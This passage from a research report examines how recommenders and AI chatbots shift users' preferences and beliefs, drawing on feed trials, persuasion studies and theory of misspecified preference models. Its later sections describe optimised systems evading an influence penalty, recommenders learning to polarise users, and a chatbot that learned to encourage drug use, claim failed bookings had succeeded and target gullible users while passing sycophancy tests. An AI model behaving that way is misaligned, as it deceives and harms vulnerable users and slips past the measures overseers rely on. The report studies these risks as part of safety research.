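Studies have found small or mixed gains from personalising an AI's arguments to its user, which should help if different arguments work on different people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods: giving the model the person's initial attitude and reasons, fine-tuning it on conversations labelled with personal information, and using such information to pick the reply most likely to persuade. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than 1. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language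 Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies comparing LLMs with human persuaders, only one of which tested personalisation.

People can differ in how easily they are moved even when personalisation gains little. Suppose Anna moves 20 points whatever the chatbot argues and Ben moves 2. Tailoring the arguments gains nothing, but a system rewarded for changing minds gains ten times as much by trying to persuade Anna instead of Ben. The language models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to select users in this way. A penalty therefore needs an estimate of how movable each person is, even if every message is generic. The trials gave the AI far less information than a chatbot collects over months of use, so they don't rule out larger gains from personalisation in that setting.

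The trials provide little evidence about unusually vulnerable people, such as someone in a mental health crisis. Costello and colleagues recruited from an online panel, screened out inattentive respondents and kept only people whose initial belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A trial with 400 participants would also include only about four people from a group that makes up 1% of users, which is too few to estimate their average shift or to learn how to recognise them.

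### When attitudes and behaviour change separately

The same conversation can also have a large effect on one outcome and none on another. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from facial recognition to pig welfare. People counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

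The first study combined five models with three types of prompt to make 15 persuasive conditions. Across these conditions, the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it correlated at only 0.05. In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55.

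The results for individual strategies are stronger evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour differ. In the first study, telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but had about the same effect on signing as they did. In the second, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. A designer who tried to limit a chatbot's influence by choosing the strategy with the smallest effect on attitudes could therefore increase its influence on behaviour.

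The chatbot also changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but affected signing mostly among those who did. This could happen if, for example, people considered signing only when their support was above 70 out of 100. None of the three people in the following example would have signed without the chatbot.

| Person | Support before | Support after | Signs | Attitude shift |
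|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who softens | 20 | 50 | No | 30 |
| Waverer who is won over | 65 | 72 | Yes | 7 |
| Supporter who had never got round to it | 85 | 85 | Yes | 0 |

A model that predicts only stated attitudes gives the opponent the largest penalty and the supporter none. A model that predicts only signatures or clicks gives the waverer and the supporter equal penalties and misses the opponent's 30-point change. Adding a choice model may not help. If it assumes a fixed link between preferences and choices, it will wrongly attribute the supporter's signature to a rise in support. To avoid this, the model must allow a conversation to affect action without changing preferences, for instance by making signing easier or prompting people to plan when they will sign.

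The petitions took little effort to sign and participants were paid to talk to the AI, so the results may not carry over to more demanding behaviour. In Talk2AI, the researchers' measures explained only 5.5% of the variation in how much of a hypothetical €100 people would donate, compared with 17% for reported opinion change.

Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and what people were willing to post. In their fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 changed beliefs by broadly similar amounts whether they argued for the theory or against it. But when either model argued for the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.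 Across all four models, arguing against the theory lowered that share by 23.9 points. A penalty on belief change alone would treat the two kinds of persuasion as about equally influential. The correlation between individual changes in belief and in sharing was 0.41 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it, so even the best linear prediction from belief change would leave more than 80% of the variation in sharing changes unexplained.

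## Testing predicted shifts against randomised experiments on platforms

Opinions and behaviour can change separately, so a dynamics model could correctly predict what people will click on under a new feed and still be wrong about how the feed affects their opinions. Testing for this error requires a randomised trial that measures both opinions and behaviour.

Researchers would first fit the model to logs from a platform's existing policies. Before launching a new policy, they would use the model to predict how far it will shift people relative to a baseline policy, and record the prediction. They would then randomly assign users to the two policies, which removes the confounding that makes ordinary logs hard to interpret, and compare the predicted difference between the groups with the measured one. A model learned from clicks has its own units of preference, so they would also have to convert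 these into points on a survey scale. Fitting this conversion to the same trial could hide an error in the predicted size of the shift, so they would need at least two new policies, one to fit the conversion and one to test the prediction.

| What researchers compare | What a wrong prediction rules out | What a right prediction leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | The dynamics model and choice model in combination | Whether preferences changed at all |
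| Average survey answers | The predicted average shift | Who shifted |
| Survey answers of the people expected to shift most | The predicted differences between people | Each person's own shift |
| Surveys repeated after the trial | The predicted retention | Anything after the last survey |
| Switching a policy on for some users and off for others | Any rule under which the two effects must be equal and opposite | Why they differ |

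The model should also predict more accurately than a baseline that assumes no shift for anyone. A prediction more than twice the size of the true effect is less accurate than a prediction of zero. The simulated people in the study by Park and colleagues would fail this test, because their responses to experiments were typically 4.9 times too large.

### What the trials measured

Any model of how a platform changes its users' preferences and beliefs would have to match the results of the main randomised feed trials on that platform, although nobody designed those trials to test such models. The largest took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological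 ones. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) cut the share of posts that came from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

Later researchers worked without the platforms' help. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a purpose-built copy of YouTube's interface and changed the mix of political videos it recommended. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026)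 used a similar extension to test five feeds, most of them meant to reduce hostility between parties, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once.

The table also includes the trial by Gauthier and colleagues from the first section. Degrees measure how warmly people feel towards a party's supporters on a 100-point scale.

| Trial | Participants and length | Effect on behaviour | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
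| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, three months | No significant change in time spent | Seven of eight estimates within 0.03 standard deviations of zero |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, about 23 minutes each | People chose more videos from the side the system favoured | Two shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise almost nothing detectable |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, seven days of altered feeds | No significant change in visits, reposts or likes | Feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.48 colder with more |
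| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, six months | Daily use down 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, up 0.32 on X | Gap between feelings towards the two parties down 1.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm came on | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when it came on, no significant change when it went off |

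These estimates are imprecise relative to their size. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree rise runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so models that predicted rises of half a degree and four degrees would both pass.

### When clicks and attitudes disagree

On the imitation YouTube, people saw four recommendations after each video. For half of the people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the rest, two did. With the slanted mix, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. But someone picking at random would also have changed their choices by about 12 points, because more videos from one side were on offer. Anyone using a model that ignored which videos were on offer would mistake this for a change in taste. Liu and colleagues mostly found no effects on attitudes, though they could reliably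 detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1.

In the Facebook trial, Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer like-minded posts, and people became more likely to comment on or reshare those they still saw, by 0.13 standard deviations. A model fitted to this behaviour might similarly indicate a growing preference for partisan content, although the surveys found no sign that people had become more partisan. The remaining posts may have been better, or people may have valued them more because there were fewer.

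On X, by contrast, feelings changed without any detectable change in engagement. A model scored only on clicks could have wrongly predicted no shift in that trial and still appeared accurate.

Piccardi and colleagues also measured some outcomes twice, which allows a test of whether effects last. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.05 points lower on a 100-point scale. The survey after the trial found no significant effect on anger, but the effect on feelings towards the other party persisted. A model with one decay rate for all outcomes would not easily fit this pattern, although the later survey asked about emotions over the whole week and used a coarser scale.

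The two experiments can also serve as the two new policies that a test requires. One cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91.2%, and the other raised it by 23.1%. If feelings change in proportion to exposure, the first result implies that the second group should have become 0.53 degrees colder. The estimated change was 2.48 degrees, nearly five times as much, so adding hostile posts may affect feelings more than removing them. But the confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 4.79, so the result is still compatible with a proportional effect.

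### Switching an algorithm on and off

The trial by Gauthier and colleagues does reject a simple rule. Under the linear rule from the first section, two groups who started alike and saw content at positions x₁ and x₀ differ after n steps by

(x₁ − x₀) · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

where a is the share of the gap between leaning and content that closes at each step. The starting point cancels out. If the algorithmic feed is always x₁ and the chronological feed always x₀, seven weeks of one instead of the other should therefore make the same difference to everybody, whichever feed they used before. Switching the algorithm off should undo as much as switching it on does.

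Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on. Switching it on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them another 0.017 in the same direction, which is not distinguishable from zero. The two estimates are nearly three standard errors away from being equal and opposite.

The easiest fix is to stop assuming that everyone's chronological feed is the same. People who switched to the algorithmic feed followed new accounts, so after the trial their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect of this kind.

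Suppose the algorithm shows content at 1. A chronological feed shows content at 0 to someone who has never used the algorithm, but at 0.9 to someone who built up their list of followed accounts while using it. With a = 0.1, ten steps of the algorithm move the first person by 0.65, while ten steps of the chronological feed move the second by only 0.065. A model with only a single opinion that drifts towards whatever the current setting shows can't reproduce the result, so a model also needs to include the accounts people follow.

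This explanation attributes the lasting effect to a change in the person's account. Conservative posts may instead persuade people in a way that removing the posts doesn't reverse. A trial that cleared the lists for a random half of users would help to distinguish the two explanations, since only the first predicts that opinions would then return to what they were.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups, since people had chosen their original feeds themselves and only 24% had chosen the chronological one. Weighting the groups to have similar demographics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, that affect how they respond.

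If the asymmetry is real, a null result from removing something is weak evidence about the effect of introducing it. The 2020 trials took away an algorithm, or some of what it promoted, from people who had often lived with it for years. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

### Years of use and everyone else's feed

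The 2020 results are compatible with very different long-run effects, so models with very different decay rates would pass a test against them. The smallest effect on hostility between parties that the like-minded trial could reliably detect was 0.019 standard deviations. Suppose the true effect after three months was about that size. If every three months added the same amount without fading, the effect would reach 0.76 standard deviations after ten years, which is very large. If each addition faded with a half-life of three weeks, the effect would be at 95% of its maximum when the trial ended and would be 0.02 after ten years.

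Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture cumulative effects over years, though they found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to changes in an algorithm within about three months, so their six-month trial probably captured the final level of the effect. But people's political feelings may take much longer to settle than their habits on a platform.

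The two browser-extension trials give some evidence that effects do not accumulate steadily. Seven days of fewer hostile posts warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees. At that rate, six months would warm them by about 55 degrees, but the six-month trial found a change of 1.5. The comparison is rough because the feeds differed, and because the longer trial measured the gap between feelings towards the two parties and did not affect what people saw on their phones.

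A longer trial would still not measure what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed. In all these experiments, participants' friends and the accounts they followed went on posting much as before. Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate these wider effects, but they expect the effects to be favourable, because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising and creators would adapt to an algorithm that rewarded constructive posts.

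A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let e be the direct effect of a new feed on one person, and suppose each person also moves by a share s of the average change among everyone else. A trial with a few thousand participants leaves that average close to zero and so measures e. When everyone gets the feed, the total effect is

e / (1 − s)

With e = 1.5 degrees, the total is 3 degrees if s is 0.5 and 15 degrees if s is 0.9. The trial would give the same result in both cases. Setting a penalty for a policy that will reach all users therefore requires an estimate of s, which none of these trials provides.

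### What this means for simulations of large shifts

Simulations often produce much faster change than any of these trials measured. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarised most users within a single session. Rates from laboratory studies also predict much faster change. The experiment with invented products implied two mere-exposure rates, the lower of which was 0.01 per viewing. Participants in the X trial who saw fewer hostile posts missed roughly 100 of them over the week. Suppose a person's warmth towards the other party is 30 degrees, and each hostile post moves it 1% of the way to zero. Missing 100 posts would then make a difference of 19 degrees, nine times what Piccardi and colleagues measured. To match their result, the rate would have to be about 0.0007 per post.

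So a designer who takes rates from the laboratory, or from an unchecked simulation, will probably set a penalty several times too high for an ordinary political feed. Even the 2.11 degrees may be high for calmer times. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the trial took place during a heated election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

Fast change may still be possible. Liu and colleagues can't rule out that a small group of people is highly susceptible, because such a group would barely change the average. To test one version of the fear that recommenders lead people down a "rabbit hole", they showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. They detected no larger shift in opinions when the videos grew more extreme than when they stayed equally extreme. But no trial has given real people a feed that an algorithm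 had optimised over many steps to change them, which is the case the simulations describe.

### Nobody seems to have run the full test

None of the papers on these trials tests a preference-dynamics model against their results, and there is no well-known example elsewhere, though one may exist. The closest thing is agreement in direction between earlier simulations and the trial by Stray and colleagues. They cite the simulations, among other evidence, as suggesting that different algorithms could reduce polarisation. Their trial found a reduction, but they don't compare its size with any simulation's prediction.

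The experiment's data would suit the test well. They include 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares, along with up to three surveys per person. A researcher could fit a model to the 2,729 people in the control group, predict the shift under each of the five new feeds, and compare the predictions with the surveys. The effects of the individual feeds were at most 0.044 standard deviations, so the comparison could reveal when a model wrongly predicts large shifts, but it would be difficult to use it to rank the feeds.

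Outsiders have less data. The public data for the published version of the X trial, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), include the surveys and engagement records. Gauthier and colleagues also released their survey data, but privacy rules required them to withhold the text of the posts and the lists of accounts people followed, which a model would need in order to explain the asymmetry they found.

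## How errors in the model become errors in the penalty

Since nobody seems to have checked a preference-dynamics model against a randomised trial, a designer should expect any such model to be wrong somewhere. Some errors make the penalty too low, some make it too high, and some direct it at the wrong users. A platform can detect only some of these errors by testing the model on choices it held out from training.

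### One policy under several wrong models

In the first section's worked example, a person who starts at 0 closes a tenth of the gap to what they see at each step, so ten steps of content at 1 leave them 0.521 higher than ten steps at 0.2 would. If the rate in the model is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the estimated shift is 0.321 and the penalty is 38% too low. The error is 50% after one step but only 7% after fifty, because the person approaches the same position at either rate.

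Suppose instead that the model has the right rate but assumes the person would have stayed at 0 without the system. The estimated shift is then 0.651, and the penalty is 25% too high because it includes change that the alternative feed would also have caused. This percentage is the same however long the exposure lasts.

Testing on held-out choices would reveal the wrong rate. By the tenth step, the model with that rate predicts a leaning of 0.401 instead of 0.651. If people click with probability σ(u), the predicted click rate is 60% instead of 66%, and the logs of a thousand users would clearly show the gap. But a model with the wrong baseline can predict every choice under the policy correctly, because its error is about a feed that these users never saw.

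The table traces other errors in the same way.

| Error in the model | True shift | Estimated shift | Penalty | Would held-out choices reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People act on their preferences twice as consistently as it assumes | 0.521 | 1.042 | Double | No, if the error is the same for everyone and every option |
| It omits trust, which raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.15 after five steps, and was fitted to new users | 0.525 | 0.321 | 39% too low | Only choices after the fifth step |
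| It assumes that shifts fade by 10% a step after exposure ends, when they fade by 5% (measured ten steps later) | 0.312 | 0.182 | 42% too low | Only choices by people returning from a break |
| It applies the average rate of 0.1 to people with rates of 0.02 and 0.18 | 0.146 and 0.690 | 0.521 for both | Too high for the first, too low for the second | Yes, if the platform compares errors user by user |
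| Its distance measure ignores the dimension that moved | 0.521 | 0 | Zero | No |

An error in the decay rate makes the penalty less accurate over time, unlike an error in the rate of change. Fifty steps after exposure ends, the penalty in the third row would be 93% too low. In the fourth row, the true average shift is 0.418, so the total penalty is 25% too high. This happens even though the average rate is right, because shifts level off as the rate rises.

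In the first row, the model wrongly infers stronger preferences from more consistent choices, as in the earlier cooking video example. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same ambiguity arises when people plan over many steps. When the error differs between tastes, as in the test by Carroll and colleagues, predictions of held-out choices do get worse.

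When the model omits a person's beliefs, the penalty can fall on the wrong behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that inferred preferences can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed will appear to dislike it. If an assistant tells her that the bridge is open, she will start to use it, and the assistant will incur a penalty for changing her preferences. The model might predict her choices well both before and after the correction, so testing it on held-out choices wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake.

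Omitting mood from the model usually makes the penalty too high. If a feed cheers people up for an evening and they click on more of everything, the model will count the extra clicks as a change in taste. The error would show up only in choices from the next day, after the mood has passed.

More data may not reduce such errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies how to infer preferences from comparisons when part of the state is hidden. Errors in estimating the hidden part add a term to the error in the inferred preferences, separate from the sampling error. More comparisons reduce only the sampling error, unless they also improve the model of the hidden state.

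### How far a small error can spread

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from what they do. Like the methods in this report, it needs a model of how values lead to behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a small error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred values.

Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred preference when people choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose people set a slider between 0 and 1, and those with stronger preferences tend to set it higher, but people with almost no preference have an odd habit of choosing settings extremely close to 0.9. The range is so narrow that the habit barely changes their overall behaviour. But if the data contain a single setting, 0.9,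 an observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer a strong preference. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the error has to occur at exactly the actions that were observed.

Their second theorem is more encouraging:

E[ (error in inferred preferences)² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(true behaviour, assumed behaviour) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how sharply choices distinguish between nearby preferences. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as a preference grows, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

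Suppose preferences lie between −1 and 1 and a user values a cooking video at 0.4. Showing the video at the top of the screen raises clicks as much as an extra 0.25 of value would, but the model leaves out position. For a preference of 0.4, the model predicts a click rate of 60%. The actual rate is 66%, so fitting the model to the clicks gives a preference of 0.65. The divergence is 0.0072 and c is 0.173, so the theorem limits the error to 0.29, close to the actual error of 0.25.

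A penalty depends on the difference between two preferences, so this error cancels if the video is at the top under both the policy and the baseline. If only the policy puts it there, the whole 0.25 becomes a false shift. If the error in each preference can be as large as 0.29, the estimated shift could be wrong by up to 0.58. Designers can't count on errors cancelling. When Carroll and colleagues gave their model the wrong choice parameters, the mistake seemed to harm its estimates of initial preferences less than its predictions of later ones.

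Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated people. In small navigation tasks, these people underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they had wrong ideas about the controls or were still learning. The researchers then trained a program to imitate 10 real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every case, inferred preferences became more accurate as the assumed model approached the true behaviour. But in the test with real players, the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the true behaviour itself. A designer who adds a plausible psychological effect to a model may not be bringing it closer to how people actually behave.

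The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person gives next-step rewards 80% of the weight of immediate ones, but the model assumes 90%. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, the paper's limit on the divergence is 20, compared with 0.0072 in the cooking example.

Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality may do more harm than the irrationality itself. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), treating every simulated person as noisily rational made inferences about their preferences much worse. The type of irrationality made far less difference when the model knew which type each person had. One short-sighted simulated person went to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to notice. The model that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. A recommender's model could similarly infer that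 someone likes clickbait nearly as much as the documentary they never scrolled down to.

### Why other researchers are more pessimistic

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked when inferred preferences are certain to rank all policies correctly. They proved that under the standard model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, the ranking is certain to stay correct only if the model's sole error is a wrong value for how consistently people choose. If the person departs from the model in other ways but still takes the best action more often than any other, the inferred preferences identify the best policy but may rank the others incorrectly.

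Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of errors. It proves that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with preferences can guarantee that a small change in behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. For example, someone who values a clip at 0.01 clicks 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at −0.01 clicks 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the click rate can reverse the inferred preference.

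This conclusion depends on how one measures error. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores the overall strength of preferences, so mistaking a preference of 0.01 for one of −0.01 counts as the largest possible error. They criticise Hong and colleagues for using the squared distance, which can be tiny even when two sets of preferences rank policies in opposite orders. This is a strong objection when the model is used to choose what to recommend. But a penalty on the size of a shift would be off by only 0.02 in the example above, so the squared distance suits it better.

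An error in the discount factor, the weight people give to the next step relative to the present one, is more serious. Suppose a video gives 900 units of enjoyment today and 1,000 units of regret tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel, so adding both to someone's preferences doesn't change the predictions of a model that assumes 0.9. With a factor of 0.91, the same video is worth −10. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close a wrong factor is to the true one, the inferred preferences can be almost unrelated to the real ones. The same is true of errors about the consequences of each action. On a music service, these could include errors about what users think the algorithm does with their likes. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, such beliefs changed how people used the buttons.

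Held-out choices may not reveal these errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that choices show only differences in value between options. With ten situations and two options in each, the choices provide 10 numbers, but the discount factor, preferences and expectations about consequences contain 211 unknowns.

However, these are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the range of possible preferences may avoid some of them. For example, limiting every value to between −1 and 1 would rule out the video with 900 units of enjoyment, but would cause a new error if someone's real preferences lay outside those limits.

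All these theorems concern fixed preferences, and nobody seems to have extended them to preferences that a system changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) comes closest. It infers the preferences of someone whose behaviour changes as they learn which actions reward them. But it assumes that what they value stays fixed, so it would attribute a change in viewing to learning even if the feed had changed the viewer's taste. A penalty based on it would be too low. A model without learning would instead count learning as a change in taste, which would make the penalty too high.

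### When a correct ranking is enough

If several policies are equally engaging and the designer wants the one that changes users least, the model only has to rank the resulting shifts correctly. The same is true when the designer is deciding which policies to test on people first. The size of the shifts also matters when the designer trades influence against engagement.

Suppose feed A shows content at 1 and earns 8 points of engagement, while feed B shows content at 0.6 and earns 6. The baseline is still content at 0.2, and the penalty is 10 points per unit of shift.

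| | Shift from A | Shift from B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of 0.1 | 0.521 | 0.261 | 2.79 | 3.39 |
| Assumed rate of 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.161 | 4.79 | 4.39 |

With the wrong rate, the model still correctly predicts that A shifts people twice as much as B, but the designer picks the wrong feed. Multiplying the penalty by 1.62 would fix this at ten steps, but at fifty steps it would make the penalty about 50% too high, because the effect of the wrong rate shrinks over time.

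Size also matters for a fixed limit on influence, such as the one Kanwal and Tran propose. Under the wrong model, a limit of 0.4 would admit feed A, even though its true shift is 0.521.

A designer who distrusts the estimated strengths of a person's preferences could measure only changes in their order. Kanwal and Tran suggest a measure of this kind for conflicts between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. A uniform error in the model's estimate of how consistently people choose would not affect it. But if a feed turned someone's slight preference for conspiracy videos into an obsession, the order would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

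### Using several models at once

A designer can calculate the penalty under every model that fits the data instead of picking one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) does this for preferences. In its example, Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another by 0.39, but the learner has only six demonstrations and comparisons. Preferences consistent with these put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the data don't show which way she prefers. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limits the error to 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

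For feed A, suppose rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 all fit the logs. The estimated shifts are 0.32, 0.52 and 0.64. For each rate, the designer should calculate the outcomes under both the policy and the baseline, then subtract. Finding the range of outcomes for each feed separately would allow the same person to respond quickly to one feed and slowly to the other, which would widen the range of shifts from between 0.32 and 0.64 to between 0.24 and 0.72.

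How to use the range depends on whether it is worse for the penalty to be too low or too high. A penalty based on the midpoint, 0.48, is off by at most 0.16. A penalty based on the top of the range is never too low under these models, but it can be twice as high as it should be. If the designer can say how probable each model is, they can instead average the penalties, weighted by those probabilities. For a squared penalty, they should square each estimate before averaging, because squaring the average ignores the disagreement between models. If influence has a fixed limit instead of a penalty, the cautious rule is to allow a policy only if the whole range falls below the limit.

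The range accounts only for errors that the models do not all share. If all three models omit trust, and trust raises the true rate to 0.2, the shift is 0.71, which lies outside the range.

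## How an optimised system exploits errors in the model

The last section was mostly about how wrong the penalty would be for a given policy. During training, the algorithm tries many policies and keeps whichever scores best. A policy can score well because it serves people well, or because the model underestimates how much the policy changes them.

In this example, the penalty weight is 1, so each score is engagement minus the shift.

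| Policy | Engagement | True shift | Estimated shift | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The model is exactly right about A and B, but training picks C, the worst of the three. The model's average error across the three policies is 1 unit, but its error for C is 3 units. If the platform's logs came only from policies like A and B, a test on held-out choices would not have revealed this error.

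Errors in the other direction do less damage. If the model overestimates the influence of a harmless policy, training discards that policy and the platform loses some engagement. Because of this asymmetry, even a model whose errors average zero will tend to overestimate the score of the policy that training selects. Suppose 100 policies have the same true score and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The selected policy's estimated score will be about 2.5 too high on average. With 1,000 policies it will be about 3.2 too high, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

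It is unclear how often optimised systems exploit errors in learned models of preference. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender trained with a penalty computed from the learned model did not do so, and its true score was slightly higher than the model's estimate. But the logs contained every slate it could show, so it had little opportunity to reach situations where the model's predictions were badly wrong.

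### Ways to lower the penalty without lowering influence

Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, so a system can evade the penalty without understanding it. At least four kinds of behaviour could do this.

| Behaviour | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving influence into variables the model omits | The model tracks tastes, so the system works on trust or mood | Argument only for penalties, but Williams and colleagues saw something similar with a filter on training data |
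| Targeting people the model describes badly | The model assumes average susceptibility, so the system concentrates on the most susceptible | Simulations show targeting of users who are easy to please, but without a penalty |
| Holding preferences still | The baseline is the initial state, so the system hides whatever might change a user's mind | Argument only |
| Shaping the data for the next model | Users whom the model predicts badly leave, and the platform refits the model on the rest | Simulated recommenders have changed who uses them, but without a penalty |

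A system benefits from keeping people's preferences fixed because of the baseline, so even a perfect model of how preferences change would not remove this incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They consider the first kind often preferable, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

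Refitting can also lower the penalty for gradual influence. Suppose the penalty is the square of the shift since the last refit. Moving someone by 1 unit in a single period incurs a penalty of 1, but moving them by 0.1 in each of ten periods, with a refit after each, incurs a total penalty of only 0.1.

### Recommenders that learned to change their users

Krueger and colleagues showed that an extra layer of training can give a system an incentive to influence users for the sake of later reward, even if it looks only one step ahead. They used population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one test, cooperating lowered a learner's immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. Learners trained only on the immediate reward almost never cooperated. With population-based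 training and large populations they often did, because those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the copying took place.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles users would click. They assumed that seeing a topic made users more interested in it and that users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated. A user model refitted at that point might look very accurate but describe hardly any of the users who had left.

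Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in the recommender.

In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender polarised its users to get more clicks later. A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned about as much. Training still settled on polarisation each time the researchers repeated it. A small penalty for polarising users might have been enough to make training favour the cruder policy, provided that the user model registered the polarisation.

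### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In 2024, Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The experiment had about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-like conversations, ticket bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. When all users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views.

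In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background information included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target gameable users when the background information did not mention gullibility. The chatbot scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

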